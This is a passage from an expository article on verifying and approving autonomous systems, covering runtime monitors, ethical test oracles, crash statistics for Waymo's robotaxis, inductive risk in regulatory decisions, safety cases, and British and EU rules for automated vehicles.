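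The monitor cannot make this choice, which depends partly on facts, such as how closely the car behind is following, and partly on how to share the risk between the passengers and everyone else. The original requirement is little help because it covers what the car should do when it can keep a safe distance. Leahy and colleagues note that researchers have done less work on what counts as reasonable behaviour when the desired behaviour is no longer possible.

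Each fallback also needs its own proof or test, which rests on its own assumptions. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on drones that inspect underground mines, where there is no GPS and a drone may lose its signal. The engineers' chosen fallback was for the drone to retrace its path and land safely. They had to consider dangers such as flying too close to the walls, hitting equipment or other objects and, at worst, causing a fire or explosion. Retracing the path is sensible because the drone has just flown it safely, but the plan assumes that nothing has moved into the tunnel since and that the drone can still determine its position. A fault that cut the signal and also disabled the sensors would defeat the plan. The engineers' analysis included a study of dependent failures, which looks for faults of this kind.

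Leahy and colleagues suggest that a system might itself assess how far a change has weakened its original verification, and warn its users or run new simulations. They acknowledge that someone would have to verify the part of the system that does the re-verifying.

### Grasping space debris

In a study that Farrell and colleagues summarise, researchers combined most of these methods on a robot for removing space debris. The robot is a service vehicle with a camera, an arm and a gripper. It has to find a suitable place to grasp a piece of debris, take hold of it and pull it closer without a collision. The grasping software already existed, so the researchers had to work out what it ought to do and then check whether it did.

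They modelled the robot's hardware and software components and wrote 20 requirements in a restricted form of English that a program can translate into temporal logic. Some concerned perception, such as whether the camera data produced a valid point cloud, a set of points in space that represents the object's surface. Others covered choosing the best grasping point, collisions, where the gripper touched the object, and how much force it applied. The team proved properties before the robot ran using Dafny, a language with a built-in program verifier. They checked conditions during operation with ROSMonitoring, a tool that monitors messages between a robot's software components.

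The researchers then tested the system in simulation and on a physical testbed. When they deliberately introduced faults, the monitors detected them. This is good evidence that the monitors work for faults that violate a written requirement, but weaker evidence about faults in general, because the researchers chose which ones to introduce.

The physical tests also showed that some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation ran into the limitations of the real hardware. Luckcuck calls the difference between design-time models of the environment and the real world the "reality gap", and argues that it can cause an autonomous system to fail. A simulator is likely to miss such problems when its builders make the same assumptions as the robot's designers. If both assume that the gripper applies exactly the force the software requests, simulated grasps won't reveal that it doesn't.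 The testbed removed some of these shared assumptions, though a laboratory on the ground still differs from orbit, where debris may be tumbling and drifts away if the gripper knocks it.

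## What tests and operating records can show

Tests and operating records can show how a car behaves even when nothing has been proved about its software. But a video of a car holding up an ambulance does not show whether the car did anything wrong. To judge that, testers need a test oracle, a procedure that decides whether an observed behaviour is acceptable. The oracle for this car has to contain a norm for how cars should behave around ambulances, unlike the oracle for a pocket calculator, which can simply be the right answer to each sum.

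### Oracles for three ethical theories

Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues (2023), in *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, propose a way to test ethical decisions without committing testers to one ethical theory. They treat the machine as a black box that receives percepts (what it senses) and responds with actions. One program generates test situations, and another compares the machine's responses with an ethical model. The paper provides a template of this model for each of three families of ethical theory.

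In duty-based ethics, an action is right if it follows the correct moral rules. The duty-based oracle gives every action a value, and the machine passes if

value of the ideal action − value of the machine's action ≤ tolerance

In the simplest version, actions are forbidden, neutral or obligatory, with one unit between neighbouring categories.

The consequence-based oracle scores a whole sequence of actions by the weighted sum of its effects on everyone involved. Delaying an ambulance by ten seconds matters more if the patient is in cardiac arrest than if the patient has a broken wrist. The tester has to know the patient's condition and decide whether the car should fail the test for harm it could not have foreseen.

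In virtue ethics, an agent is judged by how closely it resembles an exemplary one. The oracle uses a "robotic saint", a set of examples of what such an agent would do in various situations. The machine passes if everything it does is close to something the saint does, and vice versa. Another version checks whether the machine's behaviour moves closer to the saint's over longer runs. Akintunde and colleagues suggest building the saint from driving logs, with accidents as examples of what not to do. Ruling out only accidents would not be enough, because the logs would still include drivers who ran red lights and hit nobody.

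### The ambulance example

Akintunde and colleagues illustrate the duty-based oracle with a car that learns by radio that an ambulance is approaching. The car has duties to respect human life, to give way to ambulances and not to damage other cars. They score hitting a person at −2, blocking the ambulance at −1 and damaging a car at −0.5.

Suppose the car is blocking the ambulance and can give way only by scraping a parked car, but it stays where it is. Giving way would have been worth −0.5 and blocking the ambulance is worth −1, so the car falls short of the ideal by 0.5 and fails, because the tolerance is 0.1. If the car could give way only by running over a pedestrian, blocking the ambulance would be the ideal action, and the car would pass by staying where it is.

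A tester who assigned −1.5 to damaging a car would pass the car being tested in both situations, as would one who kept the original values but chose a tolerance of 0.5. The tested car behaves the same way under all these oracles, so no recording of it could show which oracle is right. Akintunde and colleagues call their values a rough indication of relative importance, and they do not set the tolerance.

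The values also leave out probability. In the paper's example, the car blocks the ambulance because giving way may damage another vehicle, and the oracle scores that possible damage as if it were certain. Multiplying each value by its probability would correct this, but it would also make −2 look far too mild for hitting a person. Giving way with a 40% chance of hitting a pedestrian would score −0.8, better than the −1 for waiting, so the oracle would fail a car that waited. Akintunde and colleagues say that values often need several dimensions. This might prevent such trade-offs, though someone would then have to decide when one dimension overrides another.

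Testers can take the ethical model from laws and policies, or have software learn it from cases that stakeholders have judged. In the proposed procedure, stakeholders review a selection of passes and fails and mark the verdicts they disagree with, and the software adjusts the model. The procedure ends when the stakeholders accept the verdicts, even if the car is still failing many tests. Groups with different concerns can each train a model and then discuss the cases where their models give different verdicts. The paper is an initial proposal and does not report a trial on a real vehicle.

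Testers can sometimes check a system without knowing the ideal action by using a metamorphic test, which compares two runs with each other. For example, a car should brake equally early for two pedestrians who differ only in skin colour. The test still depends on the norm that skin colour should make no difference.

### Choosing the situations

A car can encounter far more situations than anyone can test, so Akintunde and colleagues suggest using a search program to find revealing ones. For the ambulance example, the program would look for situations where a rule of the road clearly applies and situations where rules conflict. It would try to cover every pair of conflicting actions and avoid near-duplicates. The number of pairs grows faster than the number of duties, from three pairs with three duties to 45 with ten.

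A search like this can find faults much faster than ordinary driving, where such conflicts are rare. But the share of these tests that a car fails is not its failure rate on the road, because the program selects difficult situations. To estimate that rate, testers multiply the probability of failure in each kind of situation by how often the situation arises, and add up the results. Suppose a car hits the dummy in 1% of tests where a pedestrian steps out from behind a van at dusk, and cars encounter this once in 100,000 miles. That situation adds one collision per 10 million miles to the estimate. If it is actually twice as common, it causes twice as many collisions. The estimate also omits any dangerous situation that nobody thought of.

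### How many miles without a death?

Counting deaths on real roads avoids these estimates, but it requires an enormous amount of driving. Suppose a fleet has fatal crashes independently of one another, at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The probability that it has none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which equals 5% when *rn* is ln 20, or about 3. So if a fleet has driven *n* miles without a fatal crash, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n*. At any higher rate, the chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance would be less than 5%.

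Autonomous vehicles must drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that their fatal crash rate is below one per 100 million miles, which is close to the average for American drivers. A hundred test cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take almost 14 years to drive that far. If one fatal crash occurs along the way, the required distance rises to about 474 million miles.

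A fleet that is safe enough may well fail this test. If its true rate of fatal crashes is half the limit, it will average 1.5 in 300 million miles and have only a 22% chance of having none. The calculation also assumes that the rate stays the same, although companies keep updating their software and moving into new cities. Strictly speaking, miles driven with earlier versions of the software don't count toward testing a new one.

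### Evidence that saves miles

Engineers can shorten the wait by counting earlier evidence. In a simple Bayesian version, they treat what they already know as equivalent to *b* miles without a fatal crash. (Formally, their initial beliefs about *r* follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/*b*.) After *n* more miles without one, the upper bound is about 3/(*b* + *n*). If track tests, simulations and the record of the previous software together count as 200 million miles, the fleet needs only 100 million more. But engineers have to judge how well the earlier evidence carries over to the new car on new roads, because nobody can measure *b*, and in this example *b* makes up two-thirds of the required miles.

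Another option is to count more common outcomes, such as serious injuries or airbag deployments. This gives results much sooner, but using them to draw conclusions about deaths assumes that deaths fall when these outcomes do. A fleet could have very few ordinary collisions and still have a rare fault that kills people.

Simulation can recreate fatal situations. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

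This is good evidence that the software does not make the mistakes that caused those deaths, as long as the simulated sensors and drivers behave as real ones would. But reconstructions of human crashes cannot reveal crashes that only a machine would have, such as one that starts when a car brakes for a picture of a person on the side of a bus. The space-debris robot also showed that a system can meet its requirements in simulation and still run into hardware limits.

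### Finding out why methods disagree

Comparing a simulator with other methods can uncover its assumptions. When three methods gave different success rates for the robot that hands over a table leg, Webster and colleagues had to find out why. The formal model's success rate was nearly 100%, but the model contained guesses about how often the sensors fail. The team replaced these guesses with failure rates from the physical trials, and the result was still nearly 100%.

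The model mistakenly let the robot keep taking sensor readings for up to 100 seconds and applied failure rates to each reading, although the trials had measured them per handover. Better measurements had made no difference before the team corrected this. When the team allowed each sensor one reading per handover, the success rate fell to 90.0%. Adding the gripper's 2% failure rate lowered it to 88.2%, and including a software crash that had appeared in simulation lowered it to 88.0%.

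The 100 physical trials did not show that the real robot was free of this crash, since a fault that affects one handover in 500 has only an 18% chance of appearing in 100 trials. A clean record over 100 trials puts an upper bound of 3% on the crash rate. Webster and colleagues say the fault might exist only in the simulation, perhaps because the computer was under a different load. But they could not rule it out for the real robot, whose program had no way to handle the error.

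Another disagreement came from a faulty oracle. One requirement was that the robot should hand over the leg if the person is ready. The robot violated this requirement in 10 of 98 physical trials, where the researchers judged readiness by watching the person. The simulation recorded no violations, because the oracle counted a person as ready only if the robot's own sensors detected it. In 53 simulated runs, the sensors failed to detect that the person was ready and the robot held on to the leg. The oracle recorded these as correct refusals, under a separate requirement not to hand over the leg to someone who isn't ready.

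The physical trials did not test that separate requirement, because every volunteer was ready every time. The simulation did not test the limit on the speed of the robot's hand near people, because the robot and the person never came within 10 centimetres of each other. The formal model did not include speeds or distances. A report that listed only violations would make these untested requirements look the same as satisfied ones, so testers also need to record how often each requirement applied.

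The comparison led to recommendations such as limiting the robot's speed when it resets, because it sometimes moved too fast in both the simulation and the physical trials. However, the task was deliberately simple, and Farrell and colleagues list extending the approach beyond narrowly defined collaborative tasks as an open problem.

### The record of Waymo's robotaxis

Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, have now covered enough distance on public roads to support some conclusions without simulation. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo (2026) announced the latest results on 24 September. They compare the cars' crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo's percentages imply roughly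 these counts:

| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| An injury in a pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |

The intervals here assume that crashes follow a Poisson distribution and that the human rate is exact. They therefore allow for chance but not for mistakes in the comparison.

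The human rates come from police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Because some districts are more dangerous than others, Waymo weights the human rates toward the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, since people fail to report about 32% of them to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

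The units also have to match. If two cars collide after each has driven 100 miles, that is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed car per 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed cars, so comparing that figure with the number of human crashes could make its fleet look twice as dangerous as it is. Waymo counts crashed cars for both its fleet and human drivers. Its researchers published results for the first 56.7 million miles in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025, and the company says its latest figures use the same methods.

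The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, independently studied crash reports that several companies had filed from 2021 to 2024 (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). After removing duplicates and irrelevant incidents, its researchers judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. The uncertainty from chance alone puts the reduction between about 59% and 75%.

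In the IIHS results, the crash rate was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in what counts as reportable may explain the San Francisco figure.

IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any company except Waymo, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. The evidence that robotaxis are safer than human drivers therefore comes only from Waymo's fleet.

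### Objections to the comparison

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objects that Waymo has driven very little. According to a news report on thevergetoday.pages.dev, the group put Waymo's lifetime mileage at about 0.004% of what Americans drive in a year. Waymo replies that the precision of a comparison depends mostly on the number of events in the smaller group and the size of the difference. Waymo is right about injuries, but the objection has more force for deaths, because the company acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to show a significant difference in fatal crashes. Even if its cars had been in no fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on their fatal crash rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles.

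Critics also point out that a robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger has no one inside who could be injured. Waymo answers that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that its airbags deploy even when the car is empty. Since crashes with airbag deployments fell by about as much as injury crashes, empty seats probably explain little of the difference.

A more serious complaint is that the human benchmark is too low because it includes people who are drunk, sleepy or looking at their phones. Waymo says it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than the newest human-driven models. The newness of Waymo's cars therefore explains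 little of the gap, but the study did not separate out drunk drivers. Crash records cannot settle whether a robotaxi ought to outperform the average driver or a careful one, because that depends on how much risk is acceptable.

The results also cover only some conditions. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. The cities in the data have little snow. Waymo has not adjusted the human crash rates for time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. The cars can also ask remote staff for information in unusual situations, so the record reflects the whole service, not just the software.

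Waymo pools the results of all its software versions, arguing that separating them would leave too few miles for each. Pooling makes it hard to detect a bad update. If the newest version had driven 5 million miles without a serious-injury crash, the upper bound on its rate of such crashes would be 0.6 per million miles, almost three times the human rate of 0.21. Those miles alone could not show that the new version was safer than a human driver.

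Finally, the comparison leaves out any crash in which nothing touched the Waymo car. Waymo excludes them because police data do not count uninvolved vehicles either, which makes the comparison fair. But if a robotaxi braked for no reason and caused two cars behind it to collide with each other, the published rates would not include the accident. Logicians found that the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety also fail to cover this kind of accident.

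### Driving past school buses

Crash rates do not show whether a car obeys the law. U.S. drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be about to cross. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around such a bus. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six.

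Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November 2025 and filed a formal recall in December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix...* notes that the recall filing reported no collisions.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The total number of incidents is not public. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found the update inadequate.

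The claim that most violations came after the update is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the later period includes up to a year of driving by a growing fleet. Suppose the cars had passed 10 of the 10,000 stopped buses they encountered before the update, and 15 of 60,000 afterwards. Most violations would have come after the update, even though the rate had fallen by three-quarters. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but some violations may go unnoticed, and the cars encounter fewer school buses when schools close for the summer.

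On the available evidence, Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, but they have repeatedly broken the rule against passing stopped school buses, which protects children. A child is rarely in the way when a car passes, so most of these violations don't appear in crash records. Regulators who looked only at crashes might not discover the fault until a car hit a child.

A car may also obey every rule and still be in a crash because another driver runs a red light. Crossing a solid line to let an ambulance through breaks a rule, perhaps rightly, so an oracle for traffic law needs to include justified exceptions.

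It should be much easier to measure how often a fleet obeys the school-bus rule than how often it kills someone, because every encounter with a stopped bus tests whether the car obeys. If a fleet stopped for 3,000 buses in a row, the same 3/*n* calculation would give 95% confidence that it breaks the rule less than once in 1,000 encounters. But if Waymo counted only the buses its software recognised, it would repeat the mistake in the handover simulation and leave out the buses its cars were most likely to pass. Cameras on the buses would give a better count because they do not depend on what the car detects.

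## Acceptable risk and the decision to approve a system

A regulator who is 95% confident that a fleet of driverless cars passes fewer than one stopped school bus in 1,000 still has to decide whether that rate is low enough, and whether 95% is enough confidence. Charisi and colleagues describe machine ethics as a two-stage job, in which society decides what a machine ought to do and engineers then make sure it does. Acceptable risk doesn't fit this description well, because someone has to make another value judgement at the end about whether the evidence is good enough.

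### The argument from inductive risk

Inductive risk is the risk of accepting a claim that is false or rejecting one that is true. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that it brings values into science itself:

1. Evidence never makes an empirical claim certain.
2. So anyone who accepts a claim has to judge that the evidence for it is strong enough.
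3. How strong the evidence needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. How bad a mistake would be is a value judgement.
5. So accepting an empirical claim involves a value judgement.

Rudner pointed out that people want much better evidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

For a driverless car, let *p* be the probability that it meets a given safety limit. Approving a car that doesn't meet the limit does harm L₁, and refusing one that does meet it does harm L₂. Approval has the lower expected harm when (1 − *p*)L₁ < *p*L₂, which means

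*p* > L₁ / (L₁ + L₂)

If wrongly approving a car is nine times as bad as wrongly refusing one, *p*, the probability that the car is safe enough, has to be above 90% to justify approval, and if it is 99 times as bad, *p* has to be above 99%. Always using 95% still involves a value judgement, because by this calculation 95% is the right threshold only when wrong approval is 19 times as bad. Always asking for more evidence involves one too, since human drivers go on injuring people while a safe car waits.

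A regulator has to decide separately how much risk is acceptable and how sure it needs to be that a system meets that limit. It might set a limit of one fatal crash per 100 million miles and still have to choose a confidence level. Raising that level from 95% to 99% increases the distance a fleet must drive without a fatal crash from about 300 million miles to 461 million.

Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) extended the argument to choices that scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. One of her examples is research on whether dioxins cause cancer. Pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed tumours. A pathologist who counts borderline slides as cancerous makes the study less likely to miss a real danger but more likely to report one that doesn't exist. The insurance researchers who studied Waymo faced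 a similar choice when they judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, because counting borderline crashes makes the cars look worse.

### Jeffrey's reply

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists do not have to accept or reject a claim. They can report how probable it is and let others decide what to do. He added that the same claim may matter to many decisions, so no single threshold for accepting it could be right for all of them. For example, a batch of polio vaccine might be pure enough for animals but not for children.

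An engineer could report a 97% probability that a car meets the limit, and a minister could decide whether 97% is enough. This would suit the division of roles very well. Rudner anticipated this proposal and argued that a scientist who reports 97% has accepted the claim that the probability is 97%. Jeffrey seems right to reject this argument, because being fairly confident of something is different from accepting a statement about one's confidence.

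Douglas's examples are harder for Jeffrey to answer, because someone has to classify the slides or the crashes before anyone can report a probability. The engineer could report a result for each way of classifying them. A minister can easily consider Waymo's reduction in injury crashes with and without the adjustment for unreported human crashes. But ten such yes-or-no choices would produce 1,024 results, and someone would have to decide which ones to show the minister. Jeffrey's reply therefore removes many of the value judgements that engineers would otherwise make, but probably not all.

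Values have a limited role in this argument. A regulator who dreads brake failures has a reason to demand better evidence that the brakes work, but the dread is not evidence that they will fail.

### Four standards and two cars

The Law Commissions for England and Wales and for Scotland considered three safety standards in their review of driverless cars. A car could be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident, or safer overall than the average human driver. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), the British government's consultation on its draft safety principles, everyone who responded to the Commissions agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. A fourth standard is that the cars should not make any group of road users worse off.

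The made-up figures below are for people killed or seriously injured per 100 million miles of driving in one city.

| | Average drivers | Careful and competent drivers | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 40 | 24 | 32 | 14 |
| Pedestrians | 12 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Cyclists | 8 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Total | 60 | 36 | 48 | 32 |

Both cars are safer than the average driver. Car A is at least as safe as the average driver for every group, but it isn't as safe as a careful driver. Car B is safer overall than a careful driver, but it hurts more cyclists than average drivers do. More data would make these figures more precise, but it wouldn't show which car a regulator ought to approve.

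Car B spares 28 of the 60 people and Car A spares 12, which is a strong reason to prefer Car B. Cyclists could reply that Car B makes the roads more dangerous for them, mostly for the benefit of people in cars, and that nobody asked for their consent. A regulator could partly address this objection by approving Car B only on roads with separate cycle lanes, or by requiring its maker to fix the problem within a year.

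The table can't show whether either car meets the remaining standard, never causing an accident through its own fault, because that depends on who was to blame for each crash. Assigning blame requires a norm for how the people involved should have driven.

### Choices inside the measurements

Each figure in the table also depends on choices about what to measure. Under the consultation's tenth draft principle, comparisons should use British drivers who are unimpaired, are not distracted and follow traffic rules. Police records may identify many of the drivers who crash and do not fit this description, but they do not show how far such drivers travel. Suppose such drivers account for 24 of the 60 casualties. Leaving those out gives the 36 in the table. But if the same drivers covered 10 million of the 100 million miles, careful drivers had 36 casualties in 90 million miles, or 40 per 100 million.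 A car with a rate of 38 per 100 million would fail against 36 but pass against 40.

How to weigh severity is another choice, because the table counts a death and a broken leg equally. Suppose the 60 casualties for average drivers are 2 deaths and 58 serious injuries, and the 32 for Car B are 5 deaths and 27 serious injuries. Car B then does better only if a death counts as less than about ten serious injuries.

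The choice of groups can hide a harm or create the appearance of one. If the table combined pedestrians and cyclists as "vulnerable road users", Car B would have 18 casualties against 20 for average drivers, and no group would appear worse off. If it divided people by age, district and type of bicycle, even an excellent car would do worse for some group by chance. Under the government's sixth draft principle, companies should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The principle does not list the groups, and the word "disproportionate" seems to allow some increase. Whoever applies it must decide whether three more cyclist casualties per 100 million miles is disproportionate.

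### Is "careful" a fact or a value?

Someone might still doubt that a verifier can separate facts from values. Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that some concepts describe and evaluate at the same time. Calling a teacher cruel, for example, both describes and criticises him. Putnam denied that we can divide such a concept into a neutral description and a feeling of disapproval, because a person who did not understand what is bad about cruelty could not tell which new cases to call cruel.

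"Careful" and "reckless" are concepts of this kind. *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that "careful and competent" is the legal benchmark for human drivers in Britain. If Putnam is right, a verifier who reports that a car drives carefully is not reporting a pure observation.

The usual reply is that one can still separate the two in an argument:

1. In ordinary conditions, overtaking a cyclist at 30 miles an hour with less than 1.5 metres to spare is careless.
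2. This car overtook a cyclist at 30 miles an hour with 0.9 metres to spare, in ordinary conditions.
3. So this car drove carelessly.

The first premise is a norm, based on advice in Britain's Highway Code, and the second is mostly a measurement. A driving examiner might make both judgements at once and see at a glance that the car was careless. But the manufacturer could challenge the second premise with data from the car's sensors, or the first by arguing that 0.9 metres is enough for a machine that never wobbles. Different evidence is relevant to each dispute.

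This reply works for a single verdict, but it doesn't define "careful". A car that leaves 1.6 metres may still be careless if the cyclist is a child on a windy day, and both premises rely heavily on the phrase "ordinary conditions". An examiner can explain each verdict after giving it, but nobody has written a list of measurements that would produce all the same verdicts in advance. A test oracle needs such a list to run without a person. Putnam's point is therefore a good reason to doubt that "careful" can be completely specified, but a weaker reason to doubt that norms and facts play different parts in each verdict.

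Regulators seem to take a similar view in practice. According to the consultation, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a method for lane-keeping systems that defines a careful and competent driver as someone skilled enough to enter driving examiner training. Britain's driving test agency has helped adapt its examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles.

### Safety cases

Approving a car means combining norms, proofs, tests and records in one decision, and a safety case sets out how they fit together as claims, arguments and evidence. For pedestrian crossings, the main claim might be that the car is acceptably safe on mapped city streets in dry daylight. The supporting claims might be:

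- A car is acceptably safe if it hits pedestrians no more often than a careful driver would (a norm, perhaps from a regulation).
- The program brakes whenever it registers a pedestrian ahead (model checking).
- The detector misses pedestrians no more than a stated fraction of the time (tests on labelled images and real streets).
- The brakes stop the car within a stated distance (track measurements).
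- If these failure rates hold, the car hits pedestrians no more often than a careful driver would (a calculation, checked against crash records).

A critic who rejects the conclusion can identify which claim to dispute. This is an advantage over a set of test reports, which might not state any standard of acceptable risk.

The main weakness of a safety case is that the company seeking approval usually writes it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, largely because the people preparing it assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. An independent reviewer helps only if they look for evidence against the safety case's claims and have the expertise to find it.

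### York's ethics assurance argument

A safety case for Car B might be sound and still ignore the cyclists' complaint. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2023), from researchers at the University of York, extends the format to cover such complaints. It offers a template whose main claim is that using a particular system in a particular setting is ethically acceptable, and applies it to an imaginary robotaxi service in a city centre.

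The template uses four ethical principles. Beneficence requires the argument's writers to show that the system has benefits. Non-maleficence requires them to show that it causes no unjustified harm, and an ordinary safety case could supply much of the evidence. Respect for autonomy requires them to show that it leaves people enough control over their own lives. Justice covers how the benefits, remaining risks and constraints are distributed among everyone the system affects. Transparency supports these four principles, because nobody can check the claims without information about the system.

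The argument for Car B would probably fail on justice unless its makers could explain why cyclists should bear extra risk. The template requires them to address this question, and facts about who gets hurt are relevant to the answer, but no fact in the argument establishes when a distribution of risk is fair. A company could complete the template using a poor standard of fairness, so reviewers need to examine the argument's norms as well as its evidence.

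### Certification in three layers

Fisher and colleagues define certification as an independent body's finding that a system complies with regulations, and call it "a legal, rather than scientific, assessment". Their framework divides an autonomous system into three layers, so that regulators can ask for different evidence about each. The reactions layer handles low-level control, such as keeping a car in its lane. The rules layer applies explicit rules, such as traffic law. The principles layer handles situations where the rules conflict or that they don't cover, such as when a car could avoid a crash by crossing a solid line.

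The framework makes it clearer what a certifier is approving. Testing and control theory suit the reactions layer. Model checking suits the other two layers if their rules are explicit, but it cannot show that the priorities in the principles layer are right. Fisher and colleagues leave the question of what makes a decision good outside the scope of their paper.

Certifiers in different countries could also reach different decisions about the same principles layer. According to Fisher and colleagues, German law at the time they were writing did not let drivers break speed limits even in life-threatening situations. Under that rule, a car that speeds only to avoid an accident would fail certification in Germany, even if most people approved of its decision.

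Their 2020 paper reported that engineers could not yet turn written standards into formal specifications that checking tools could use, and that most standards said little about autonomy or uncertainty. The newer vehicle rules do address autonomy but still rely mainly on documents that people have to read and judge.

### Britain

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle drives itself "safely" if it travels to an "acceptably safe standard", and "legally" if it has an "acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic infraction. Both definitions require someone to decide what is acceptable. For safety, the Secretary of State must write a statement of principles. The principles must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for road safety in Great Britain to be better than it would be without them. The Secretary of State must consult businesses,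 road users and road safety groups, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the first statement before the Secretary of State can authorise any vehicle.

This divides the roles unusually clearly. Parliament and the minister set the standard, and a company, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for keeping the vehicle up to it. The minister then judges whether a vehicle meets the standard in the places and circumstances where it will drive. Companies commit an offence if they give false safety information or withhold required information. The individuals responsible can go to prison for up to five years, or up to 14 if the offence hid an increased risk of a kind of incident and an incident of that kind then killed or seriously injured someone. The minister can suspend an authorisation after a single traffic infraction, even though the test for granting one allows a low risk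 of infractions.

The government published ten draft principles in June 2026, and the consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act also permits a higher one. The government argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that adopting one could conflict with international rules and would delay the benefits of safer cars. The last reason is an inductive-risk argument because it counts the harm of keeping good cars off the road.

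The draft has no numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions compared with human drivers. The government says that early British fleets will be too small for statistically significant results, that a fair benchmark would be hard to set, and that collision figures arrive too late to help with the first authorisation. It proposes instead to assess behaviour, including how a vehicle anticipates hazards and treats cyclists. It expects vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers to be as safe as those drivers, and to improve road safety overall.

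Both expectations are empirical claims, and either could be false. A driving test works for people partly because a person who drives well for an hour probably won't mistake a picture on a bus for a pedestrian the next day, but a machine might. Overall road safety also depends on which journeys the cars replace. If people use them instead of driving, injuries will probably fall, but if many use them instead of buses, the extra traffic could cause more injuries even though each car drives carefully. The minister will have to publish a yearly report on whether the vehicles are meeting both aims, so operating records can later show whether the government was right.

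In May 2026 the official text of the Act still marked the part containing these rules as not yet in force.

### The European Union

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires fully automated vehicles to be free of "unreasonable risk". A risk is unreasonable if the overall risk to passengers and other road users is higher than with manually driven vehicles in comparable services and situations. Both cars in the table would seem to pass on this definition alone, since it adds everyone's risk together. However, Car A would fail if the comparable service is a taxi and professional taxi drivers have only 45 casualties per 100 million miles.

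Some norms in the regulation are more specific. When a threat to someone's life is unavoidable, the system may not weigh people by their personal characteristics, which rules out using the regional preferences that the Moral Machine recorded. It also may not prioritize the lives of people inside the vehicle over those outside.

The regulation also requires a vehicle travelling at up to 60 kilometres an hour on urban and rural roads to avoid hitting a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 kilometres an hour. This walking speed is slightly below the average crossing speeds that the IEEE working group found. The requirement is a minimum, and the vehicle must still be free of unreasonable risk when people walk faster. If a pedestrian emerges from behind an obstacle, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 kilometres an hour before impact.

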